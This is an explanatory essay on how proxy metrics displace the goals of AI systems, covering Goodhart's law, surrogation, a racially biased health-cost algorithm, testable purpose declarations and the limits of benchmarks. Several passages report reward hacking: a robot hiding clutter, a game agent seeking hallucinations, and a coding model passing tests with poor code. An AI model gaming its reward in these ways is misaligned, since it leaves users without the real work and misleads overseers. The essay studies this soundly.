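# Revising an AI system's purpose when a proxy metric displaces its goal

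## Goals, declared purposes and the metrics that stand in for them

People build AI systems to produce some effect in the world, such as an earlier diagnosis, a delivered parcel or a pupil who can add fractions. That effect is the system's goal, whether or not anyone has written it down. Such goals are usually hard to measure, so the organization that builds the system (the developer) trains and tests it against a number that is easier to collect, called a proxy metric or proxy. The organization that uses the system (the deployer) often manages it by the same number. This substitution does little harm while the proxy rises and falls with progress toward the goal. Displacement occurs when decisions serve the proxy even where it conflicts with the goal. Preventing, noticing and correcting displacement draws on statistics, accounting research, philosophy, machine learning and law.

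A declared purpose is the organization's written statement of what the system is for, whom it serves, and what limits apply to it. It sits, or should sit, between the goal and the proxy. Unlike a goal, which can exist only in people's heads, a declared purpose is a document that someone with the authority can change.

### From a goal to a trained behavior

A parcel company might want a chatbot for customers whose deliveries have gone missing. The goal is for these customers to get their parcels or their money back. The declared purpose might read "to help customers with delivery problems, within the refund policy". The company's proxy is the star rating customers give when the chat closes. The developer trains the model toward replies that earn high ratings, and managers keep whichever version has the best average. The model's trained behavior is then three steps away from the goal, with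 the declared purpose and the proxy in between.

Whoever writes the declared purpose may leave out people whom the system affects without ever talking to them, such as a neighbor who keeps receiving other people's parcels. They may also leave out a limit that seemed too obvious to write down, such as not promising a refund that will never come. Replacing the purpose with a proxy metric leaves out more. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) points out that customers can rate only what they notice right away, yet businesses let such ratings shape bonuses, hiring and strategy. Customers rate the chatbot before their parcels arrive, so the rating reflects how courteous the conversation was and how plausible the promise sounded.

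Training then strengthens whatever raised the rating. A warm apology and a confident delivery date may raise it as much as tracing the parcel would, with far less effort. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same step with a hypothetical household robot whose designer wants a tidy home and rewards it for reducing visible clutter. The robot could earn that reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. The paper also collects 26 anecdotes from real research. In one, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which passed for success. The collection favors surprising cases, so it is good evidence that such behavior happens but doesn't show how often.

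*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why proxies are close to unavoidable. People cannot observe most abstract goals directly. They also cannot foresee every consequence of an action, so even a well-chosen proxy fails in ways its designer did not anticipate. Finally, to choose consistently among many options, they have to rank them, which in effect means putting them on a single scale. In a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the paper's last author, the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza, says that the objective function of an AI system (the formula that training tries to maximize or minimize) is by definition a proxy for what people want from it. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, notes a benefit of proxies, which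 is that they make decisions possible where the true value is too complicated to measure. He treats it as an open question when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

When a metric displaces the goal it stands for, the problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The popular wording is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why this happens, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper's basic set-up, a regulator (whoever does the choosing) cares about a goal G but sees only a metric M, and accepts the options whose M is above some threshold.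 Raising the threshold is one form of optimization pressure, the general term for how strongly training, selection or incentives push a proxy upward.

Regressional Goodhart results from the noise in any imperfect metric. A regulator who selects for high M selects for errors that happen to raise M as well as for real quality. A developer who trains fifty versions of a model and ships the one with the top test score should expect it to do somewhat worse in use than the score suggests.

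Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where nobody has observed how M and G relate. For example, a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to predict which answers people will prefer, learns from ordinary answers. Optimizing hard for its score can produce answers unlike any in its training data, and its predictions about those answers may be worthless. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the fitted relation was an approximation that holds only in the familiar range from cases where the true relation itself changes beyond some boundary.

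Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own intervention breaks the correlation between a metric and the goal. Suppose careful answers tend to be long, so a developer uses length as a measure of care. Training the model to write longer answers raises the metric without making the answers more careful. This can happen even when the data is good, because the correlation was real until the developer acted on it.

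Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. For example, website owners who want visitors study how a search engine ranks pages and design their own pages to rank highly, whether or not those pages answer anybody's question. A special case is the cobra effect, in which the regulator's own incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

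The categories overlap. The robot that hides clutter is a causal case if one treats it as the designer's instrument, because the designer has in effect changed what is visible without removing the mess. It looks more like a cobra effect if one treats the robot as an agent that responds to a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant draw the same distinction for a teacher who alters grades. The choice of category mostly affects where one looks for a fix.

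The regressional case is simple enough to work through. Write

score = goal + noise,

where the noise is independent of the goal and has the same variance, v. Measure both score and goal from their means. The covariance between score and goal is v, because independent noise adds nothing to it. The variance of the score is v + v = 2v. The slope that predicts the goal from the score is the covariance divided by the variance of the score, v/2v, so

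expected goal = ½ × score.

This is the exact expected value if goal and noise are both normally distributed. Otherwise, equal variances guarantee only that it is the best straight-line prediction. Suppose candidate models average 50 on a test, with true quality on the same scale, and one model scores 70. The best estimate of its true quality is 60, with the other 10 points attributed to luck. If the noise had three times the variance of the goal, the slope would be a quarter and the best estimate would be 55.

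The slope also shows why this mechanism, by itself, weakens a proxy without reversing it. It is positive everywhere. A model that scores 80 has an expected quality of 65, better than the 60 of the model that scored 70, though the gain is half what the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but the harm is limited: the developer is disappointed, and has perhaps paid too much for the search. Discounting the winning score, or testing the winner again on fresh tasks, deals with most of it. (Noise with very heavy tails can behave worse under strong selection, which belongs with the mathematics of over-optimization.)

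Under the other mechanisms, raising the metric can reduce the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of a changed regime, the goal equals the metric plus one constant up to a boundary, and the metric plus a different constant above it. If the boundary is 80 and the constants are 0 and −30, a system with a metric of 79 delivers 79 units of the goal, while one with a metric of 81 delivers 51. In causal cases, they write, extreme interventions can do less good than moderate ones, and further optimization can be counterproductive. Inflating a score does not in itself harm the goal, but it does when it uses effort, money or space that would otherwise have served the goal. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. Research improves at first, but later the staff publish many variations on the same paper because the count does not include originality.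 In the cobra story, the reward led to more cobras than there had been before it.

How to respond to a disappointing score depends on the mechanism behind it. If noise is the whole explanation, selecting harder still helps a little, but in the other three cases it may be the wrong response.

### How people come to treat the number as the goal

All four mechanisms can operate without anyone mistaking the metric for the goal. A manager can know that the star rating is not the service and still have nothing else to manage by. But people also forget the distinction, and sociologists, accounting researchers and philosophers have each given this a name.

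The oldest of these concepts is goal displacement, which John and colleagues trace in part to a 1940 work by the sociologist Robert Merton. In a bureaucracy, officials adopt a rule or procedure because it serves some purpose, and over time they come to value compliance for its own sake. In John and colleagues' catalogue of cases, the original goal can be anything, and something that had only instrumental value replaces it. The concept is not limited to numbers, so it also applies to an AI developer whose staff treat a passed checklist as equivalent to a safe system.

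In accounting research, surrogation means managers acting as though a measure were the strategic aim it represents. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the word in *Lost in Translation*. They explain the behavior as attribute substitution, the tendency to replace a hard question with an easier one. In two experiments, they found surrogation strongest when managers' pay depended on a single measure of the aim, and weaker when it depended on several.

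Another researcher, Akinyele (2019), ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*. He recruited 80 people online and asked each to act as general manager of a city water treatment plant that needed to cut costs. They chose among nine treatment options proposed by a consultant, all within the acceptable numerical range, in which greater savings meant lower water quality. Participants read that lower quality could seriously affect the very old, the very young and the sick. Half received a fixed sum and half a bonus of 20 percent of the savings. Akinyele took a higher-numbered choice as a sign of stronger surrogation. The average choice was 4.56 under fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. He also expected surrogation to be stronger under a rigid, controlling city council than under a flexible one, but found no significant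 difference.

This result does not clearly show that participants lost sight of the goal, because the bonus rewarded the same choices that the experiment counted as surrogation. A participant who understood the difference between savings and safe water but wanted the money would have chosen the same way. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even with no pay attached. It also supports the view that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal separate. If this holds more widely, removing a metric from the bonus scheme will not be enough to prevent surrogation while managers still see the metric on a dashboard.

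Choi, Hecht and Tayler's second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), found that managers who took part in choosing a strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. Engineers who help to set a system's purpose may likewise be less likely to mistake its metrics for that purpose than engineers who are handed a target. This extrapolates from business strategy to a different kind of work, but it is easy for an organization to try.

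Neth describes value capture, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, as the replacement of complex values by simplified metrics. For example, someone who cares about health ends up caring about step count, or someone who cares about good research ends up caring about citations. According to Neth, Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the values themselves. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it less clear what, because every proxy leaves out part of what people value and some proxies are still worth having.

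Surrogation and value capture call for different treatment, though they are easy to confuse. A manager affected by surrogation still wants satisfied customers but is mistaken about what the score shows, so many complaints from customers who gave five stars might correct the mistake. Someone affected by value capture wants the score itself and may not be swayed by the same complaints. An organization full of such people is unlikely to revise a purpose because of evidence alone.

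### How general the pattern is

John and colleagues argue that the same phenomenon, which they call proxy failure, occurs in monetary policy, school tests, corporate targets, academic publishing, machine learning, animal courtship and addiction. In their account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. There is pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal whenever the feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some ways of improving the proxy do not advance the goal.

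In 1902, French officials in Hanoi, fearing plague, paid residents for dead rats. As the corpses piled up, the officials instead paid one cent for each rat tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but soon people saw live rats without tails in the streets, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the program, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

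The Hanoi breeders gamed their metric deliberately, but John and colleagues argue that selection or reinforcement can make a proxy fail without anyone intending it. Peacocks do not plan to deceive peahens, and no part of an addict's brain intends to game the dopamine signal, which the brain uses as a rough measure of value. AI developers should therefore expect ordinary training to produce divergence between proxy and goal, without assuming that the model has motives. The strength of the general claim is harder to judge. The long list of failures does not show how many proxies have worked for decades, and John and colleagues concede that nobody has yet rigorously tested the link they propose between a system's complexity and proxy failure.

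The paper also does not claim that pressure must end in failure. Some proxies cannot rise unless the goal does too, such as signals that an animal cannot fake. Others remain informative even when inflated. If every school grade drifts upward, the ranking of pupils may stay the same. Pressure on the regulator also helps. In Braganza's example from the interview, a firm whose internal targets led it to make unusable products would not last in a competitive market, and its managers know that. He adds that profit is only a proxy for welfare. The paper predicts that failure will persist where regulators face few constraints, as in some public institutions.

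One of the commentaries that the journal printed alongside the paper disputes its reading of Hanoi. It argues that the count of dead rats was part of a set of exploitative colonial practices, not a faulty proxy. Those practices aimed to build an ideal France in Asia, with French sewers that inadvertently gave rats an excellent home. More generally, the commentary argues that people always translate ideas such as justice, hygiene or safety into many different standards, and that it is a mistake to treat one of them as the only and definitive version.

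This does not refute the claim about pressure, because the bounty rewarded tails and breeding rats was a way to get them, whatever the officials wanted. But it weakens the idea that an organization starts with one clear goal and a proxy drifts away from it. If the officials mainly wanted to display colonial order, the rat count may have served them rather well for a time. So before blaming a metric for displacing a declared purpose, it is worth asking whether the organization ever pursued that purpose.

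### Three conditions that need different remedies

A metric can stop tracking what people want from a system for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

The proxy may have been poor from the start. The parcel company's customers give their rating before the parcel arrives, so the rating may never have predicted well whether it would. If so, ratings and outcomes will be only weakly related in records from before anyone trained on the rating. Optimizing more gently will not help, because the rating was a weak predictor to begin with. The company needs a different measure, such as whether the parcel arrived within a week. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, can have the same defect.

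The proxy may instead have been sound at first and become less reliable once the model was trained on it. Perhaps customers once gave five stars mainly when the chatbot had found their parcel, but after a year of training the model could get five stars whether or not it had. In that case, the records show the link between ratings and found parcels weakening while the average rating climbs. The company can stop training on the rating and only monitor it, or add measures of other parts of the goal. Braganza considers a combination of proxies almost always useful, but he also warns of a "proxy treadmill", in which each added measure leaves a new gap that requires another, until measuring takes up time and money meant for the work.

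The third possibility is that the goal itself has changed. Suppose the company begins to carry medicines, and its customers now care far more about a reliable delivery date than about a refund. The rating might still track the old goal as well as it ever did. But a better metric for refunds would only make the system more efficient at something that is no longer the customers' main concern, so the declared purpose has to change before the metric does. John and colleagues note that in markets and academic life, the goal may be a social agreement that keeps shifting.

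Real cases will often be mixed. A proxy can also decay without optimization pressure because its surroundings have changed. John and colleagues expect even random change to cause this, since any proxy reflects the limited conditions in which someone chose it, which for an AI system are the conditions of its training. Optimizing less does not repair a proxy that has decayed this way. Comparing old and new records can distinguish a poor proxy from a decayed one, provided that someone kept outcome evidence, meaning observations of what happened to people after they used the system, collected separately from the proxy. The comparison cannot establish that the goal has changed. To establish that, the company has to ask the people the chatbot serves, and it should be wary of its own answer, because "our goals have evolved" is also the most comfortable explanation for a missed target.

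## Declaring a purpose that evidence can contradict

An organization can easily say that its goals have evolved if nobody can check what they were. Writing the purpose down before the results come in makes the check possible, provided that some result could show the purpose wasn't met. The parcel company's declared purpose, "to help customers with delivery problems, within the refund policy", doesn't meet that condition. If parcels stay lost, the company can point to customers who received a polite and accurate explanation and call that help.

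Strictly speaking, a purpose is neither true nor false, so evidence can contradict only the factual claims that go with it, namely that the system produces the intended effect and that the proxy rises and falls with that effect. A testable declaration includes those claims in writing, along with the findings that would prove them wrong.

### The contents of a testable declaration

A testable declaration for the parcel chatbot could look like this. The numbers are invented, and a real company would have to debate them.

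| Part | Entry for the parcel chatbot |
|---|---|
| Intended effect | A customer with a missing parcel has the parcel or a refund within 14 days |
| People it is for | Everyone who reports a missing parcel, including those who abandon the chat |
| Harms it may not cause | Promising refunds that the company will not pay; redirecting parcels to neighbors who have not agreed to take them |
| Proxy | The star rating at the end of the chat |
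| Linking assumption | Customers who give five stars get their parcel or refund in time more often than customers who give three or fewer |
| Refuting evidence | Delivery and refund records that show little or no such difference |
| Review triggers | The difference stays below 10 percentage points for three months, or the company finds 20 broken refund promises in a month |
| Review date | Twelve months after launch, whatever the results |

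The assumption linking the proxy to the goal is the easiest part to leave out, because the people who chose the proxy may not think of it as an assumption. Kusner and Loftus argue in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that developers need to state clearly what they assume about variables they cannot observe. In their example, a developer who predicts health needs without data on access to care has to work out how access affects health costs.

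The refuting evidence has to come from a source other than the proxy, such as delivery and refund records, which don't depend on how customers felt about the chat. Another customer survey would have the same weakness as the rating.

The company should set the triggers before it sees any results, because people can explain away almost any disappointing figure afterwards. Triggers cover only the failures that somebody foresaw, so the declaration also needs a review date that does not depend on them.

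Declaring a purpose that evidence can contradict requires more of a developer than completing a checklist. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for health care, rightly includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A developer can answer yes in good faith and stop there, whereas a declaration also requires the developer to name the finding that would change that answer to no.

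### An algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a missing linking assumption involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*). These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems wanted to offer them to the patients who would benefit most.

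The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

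Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Outside researchers usually see only what a commercial algorithm produces. In this case they had the inputs, the scores, the quantity that the algorithm predicted, and later medical records. They could therefore ask whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups, which is the case if

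average Y for White patients with score R = average Y for Black patients with score R.

Y can be any outcome. The algorithm roughly passed when Y was next year's spending but failed when Y was health. Obermeyer and colleagues report that Black patients at the median score cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and that in the top 5 percent of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 percent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores.

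Both results can be true because equally sick patients did not receive equal care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. The paper suggests likely reasons, including transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. A model that predicts spending accurately reproduces this gap, so cost was a poor proxy from the start, and a more accurate cost model would not have helped.

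To estimate how much the gap mattered, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The 46.5 percent comes from a simulation that used patients' recorded health in the year to be predicted, which no model has in advance, so it is not the result of a repaired algorithm. To learn what a real model could do, the researchers trained three new ones on the same kind of data, changing only the label, the quantity that the model learns to predict. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent.

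| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and the group accounted for more of the illness. The change also made predictions of spending somewhat worse, which matters only to the extent that the program exists to control spending.

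Doctors' judgment did not make up for the fault. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, and the difference is not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have given 26.9 percent. If a declaration relies on a doctor's final decision as its safeguard, that is another assumption to test.

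### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84 percent reduction.

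Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they hoped to include such improvements in a future round of the product's development. This plan does not establish that hospitals ever received a corrected version.

The seller, Optum, responded differently in public. According to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, it welcomed the research for confirming that its model predicted cost very well, "which is what it was designed to do". The AI Incident Database records that New York's regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

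The study's researchers offered free help with removing bias from other health algorithms, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* reported. Milliman (2020) tested its own risk models with metrics similar to the study's, although a vendor's account is weak evidence about its own product. In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review the use of race-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a later study, reports that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking algorithms in use.

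### A declaration that would have exposed the fault

Whether the algorithm failed depends on its purpose, which can be described in at least three ways. Obermeyer and colleagues describe its stated goal as predicting complex health needs so that hospitals could target a program at them. They also accept that the program existed partly to reduce costs. In its reply, Optum treats cost prediction as the purpose. The algorithm predicted health needs badly but costs very well. Comparing it with other products would not have settled whether it failed, because an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged accuracy by how well each predicted cost.

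There were also two assumptions between the proxy and the goal. Health systems wanted the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm's makers then assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would have the highest costs. A hospital that had put this in writing before the first patient was scored might have produced something like this:

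> The score helps the hospital find the patients whose health would improve most with extra nursing and appointments. It covers all primary care patients in the included insurance plans, even those who rarely see a doctor. It must not rank patients lower because they have had less access to care. The score predicts next year's medical spending. The hospital uses spending because it assumes that the sickest patients gain the most from the program and that equally sick patients have equal spending. The first assumption is wrong if sicker patients who enroll improve no more than healthier ones. The second is wrong if one group of patients is clearly sicker than another at the same score. Each year the hospital will compare chronic illness and laboratory results across groups defined by race, sex, age and type of insurance. If it finds a gap of more than 10 percent near the enrollment cutoff,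 the hospital and the developer must reconsider the spending target within 60 days. They will review the whole declaration after two years in any case.

The gap of 26.3 percent would have fired that trigger at the first annual comparison. The fault was foreseeable, though a test for it is easier to write in hindsight. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The manufacturer also had the records to check for the fault, since it could repeat the study on data it already held.

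Such a check does not need millions of patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a later method that its developers tried on this problem with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients. They report that it could identify the least biased of the three labels. Because they knew where to look, the result supports the claim that a small sample is enough to test a stated assumption, but it is weaker evidence that a small sample is enough to find a problem nobody suspects.

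The relabeling addressed only the assumption about spending. It did not test whether the sickest patients gain the most from extra care. Some patients may be too sick for a nurse's phone call to help, while the same call might keep a moderately ill patient out of the hospital. Testing this assumption requires evidence of how the program affected the health of the people who joined it.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

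One school of thought would ignore the declared purpose and look only at results. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, coined the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". In his book *The Heart of Enterprise*, as quoted by Quality Digest, he wrote that a good observer imputes a system's purpose from its actions. According to nelhage (2025), Beer called the maxim a statement of "bald fact" and a better place to start than good intentions or moral judgment in a lecture at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002).

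This can be read as methodological advice to watch what the system does before asking anyone what it is for. nelhage, who admits to not having read Beer extensively, takes it roughly that way. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends assuming from the start that a system's outputs are exactly what it was designed to produce. That assumption would mean the algorithm was built to pass over sick Black patients, which goes well beyond the evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues present the case as an example of how bias can arise inadvertently.

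In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does (POSIWID). He wrote that, by its logic, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients. Reddy quotes and disputes this example in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. Alexander expanded on his objections in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One is that people need to distinguish aims from side effects. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, and it is useful to be able to say that only carrying passengers is their purpose.

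His stronger argument is that the cancer hospital's stated purpose predicts what its staff will do next better than its current results do. Suppose someone offers the hospital a cheap change that would cure more patients. If its purpose is to cure as many as it can, it will probably accept, whereas a hospital whose purpose is to cure exactly two-thirds should refuse the change, which no real hospital would do.

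The replies mostly defended a narrower claim than Beer's. Reddy thinks the maxim works best where incentives inside an organization produce the bad result, as in a civil service that claims to want rapid innovation but rewards caution. *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (robotelvis, 2025) rewords the maxim to refer to incentives directly. That version suits machine learning unusually well, because a developer can look up what training rewarded. The health-care algorithm was rewarded for predicting costs accurately. This identifies the proxy, but the hospital still has to decide whether cost prediction is what it wanted. One commenter on robotelvis's post objected that the new version still overgeneralizes.

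Alexander quoted another reader, who defended the maxim as a reply to managers who answer every bad result by restating their good intentions. This reader argued that keeping a system once its results are known amounts to accepting those results. Alexander agreed that the maxim makes more sense against such managers but doubted that many exist. In his experience, defenders of a failing system say it needs more money or someone else is to blame.

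### Known effects as evidence of what an organization accepts

The reader's argument is stronger than the maxim, though it needs some conditions. Here, an organization accepts an effect if it knows about the effect, could avoid it without giving up too much, and carries on anyway. Accepting an effect is weaker than intending it. A bus company that knows about its emissions and keeps running diesel buses has accepted the emissions, but it is still trying to move passengers.

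The conditions matter because keeping a system is informative only if an organization that minded the harm would probably have changed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an organization that accepts the harm has a 90 percent chance of leaving the system alone for a year. An organization that minds the harm but doesn't know about it is equally likely to leave the system alone, so an observer learns nothing from a year without change. If the organization that minds does know, and the repair is expensive, the chance might be 70 percent. An observer who initially thought acceptance and objection equally likely should then put the probability of acceptance at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent. If the repair is cheap, the chance might be 20 percent, and the probability of acceptance rises to about 82 percent.

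In the health-care case, nothing in the paper suggests that the manufacturer knew about the gap before the 2019 study, so we can infer little from its earlier sales about what it would have tolerated. After the study, the manufacturer had confirmed the gap on its own data and seen that changing the label removed most of it. If anyone had kept selling or using the old version knowing this, that would have been much stronger evidence that they accepted the gap.

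Leah Libresco Sargeant, another of Alexander's readers, borrowed a related test from the Catholic principle of double effect. She asks whether the system would switch if it could do the good without the bad. The cancer hospital plainly would. Alexander found the test interesting but pointed out that an organization may not have a single answer. If a charity could help the poor equally well without paying its chief executive, its donors and board might want to switch while the chief executive would not. For an AI system, this means asking who turned down the repair and whether that person had the authority to decide.

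A declaration with review triggers makes it easier to tell whether an organization has accepted what its system does. Without one, managers can say for years that they had not realized what the system was doing. When a trigger fires, the organization knows from that date, and its response can be compared with what it promised to do.

### The risk of stating the purpose too narrowly

Defining a purpose by a measurement makes it testable, but the measurement can then displace the goal again. Suppose the hospital, in response to the study, declares that the program exists to enroll the patients with the most active chronic conditions. This measure is precise and better than cost, but a condition appears in the records only after someone has diagnosed it. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so counting conditions may bring back some of the bias that affected spending.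 Clinics that want more places for their patients can also record more diagnoses even when those patients are no sicker.

A narrow purpose also rules out judgments the hospital may want. A doctor might enroll a man with only one chronic condition because his wife, who managed his medication, has just died. Enrolling him would be an error under the narrow purpose, even though it is a sensible use of the program under the broad one.

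Obermeyer and colleagues write that there is no single, precise way to measure health. They counted chronic conditions but also checked laboratory results, which depend less on how readily a clinic records diagnoses. The hospital's declaration could likewise separate the purpose from its tests. It would state the purpose in ordinary language, as finding the patients whose health would improve most with extra care. It would then list several measures, each with its own trigger, and say that they are evidence and that the hospital may replace them. Tying managers' pay to several measures would also help prevent surrogation.

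Under this arrangement, a hospital could still replace each measure as soon as it shows a bad result and leave the broad sentence untouched, so that no evidence could ever contradict the purpose. The hospital can keep every dated version of the list, and run an old measure alongside its replacement for at least one review, so that a change of measure cannot hide a bad result.

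## Why a benchmark cannot show that its tasks still stand for real use

The hospital in the health-care case could have tested its assumption about spending because it held two records for each patient, the algorithm's score and the patient's later health. A benchmark supplies only scores, which developers use to support claims about broader abilities, such as programming skill or fitness to advise patients. How well the scores support such a claim depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the concept for traits they could not observe directly, such as personality.

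### Identical scores with different outcomes

Suppose a bank and a game studio are both considering the same coding model, which passes 80 percent of the tasks on a public benchmark. At the studio, programmers would keep nine in ten of the changes that pass its tests. At the bank, where code also has to satisfy auditors, programmers would keep four in ten. Both companies see the same 80 percent. The general argument has four steps:

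1. A benchmark yields scores on fixed tasks.
2. Whether those tasks stand for real use depends on a relation between the scores and what happens when people use the system.
3. Two settings can have identical scores and different relations, as the bank and the studio do.
4. Any calculation from the scores alone has the same inputs in both settings, so it gives the same answer in both and cannot reveal which relation holds.

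The two settings can also be the same company at two different times, and the proxy can then displace the goal without anyone noticing. In a hypothetical case, a developer improves a coding model, and users never keep work that fails the tests.

| | Before | After, if users stay as satisfied | After, if users become less satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of passes that users accept | 70% | 70% | 50% |
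| Accepted work, as a share of all tasks | 42% | 56% | 40% |

The developer sees the score rise from 60 to 80 percent whether or not users still accept the same share of passing work. But if that share falls to 50 percent, users accept the new model's work on only 40 percent of tasks, compared with 42 percent for the old model. The gain disappears once the share falls to 52.5 percent. Training could plausibly cause such a drop, for example by rewarding code that passes the tests but is hard for anyone else to maintain.

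A larger benchmark would not help. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what a score supports by itself. For a model f and a test of n items, the benchmark reports the average error

R̂(f) = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all n items,

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its correct answer, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. This average estimates R(f), the error to expect on new items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the model did not learn from the test items, if the items are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. Adding items makes the estimate more precise for that population. It provides no information about whether the bank's work comes from the same population.

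For any wider conclusion, Freiesleben and Zezulka use the schema

M and A → I,

in which the measured scores M support an inference I only together with further assumptions A, each of which needs its own evidence. On the account of validity that they adopt, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and not to the test. A score of 80 percent may be good evidence that a model fixes more of a certain kind of bug than last year's model did, and poor evidence that it will save the bank's programmers any time.

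### Failures, rankings and borrowed evidence

Benchmarks still have several uses, including exposing failures. If a model cannot fix a simple, clearly described bug under fair conditions, the bank has reason to doubt that it can do harder work. A pass is much weaker evidence that it can.

Evidence about outcomes can also make a benchmark useful as a rough predictor for a while. If the bank checks 200 passing changes and finds that its programmers keep 80 of them, it can expect them to keep about 40% of later passing changes. That estimate is reliable only as long as the model, the programmers and the kind of work stay roughly the same. A new version of the model trained to do better on the same benchmark could make it wrong.

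Benchmarks may also rank systems correctly even when the systems' absolute scores mean little. The machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt argues this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including the one from Goodhart's law, but still thinks their success needs explaining. Statisticians recommend locking test data away, yet machine learning advanced even though its researchers put their test data on the internet and competed on it for years.

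His explanation is that model rankings replicate across datasets, even though accuracy figures do not. The models that did best on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, were largely those that did best on ImageNet, the much larger photograph collection behind the deep learning advances of the 2010s. Researchers then used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

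Researchers found this relation by going beyond a single benchmark, and the evidence for it is real. But it relates one set of labeled pictures to another, so it does not establish that a higher-ranked model serves its users better. The relation also depends on how the researchers trained the models. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes testing AI with human exams, reports Hardt's argument with the condition that rankings are stable only when all the models have learned from the same data.

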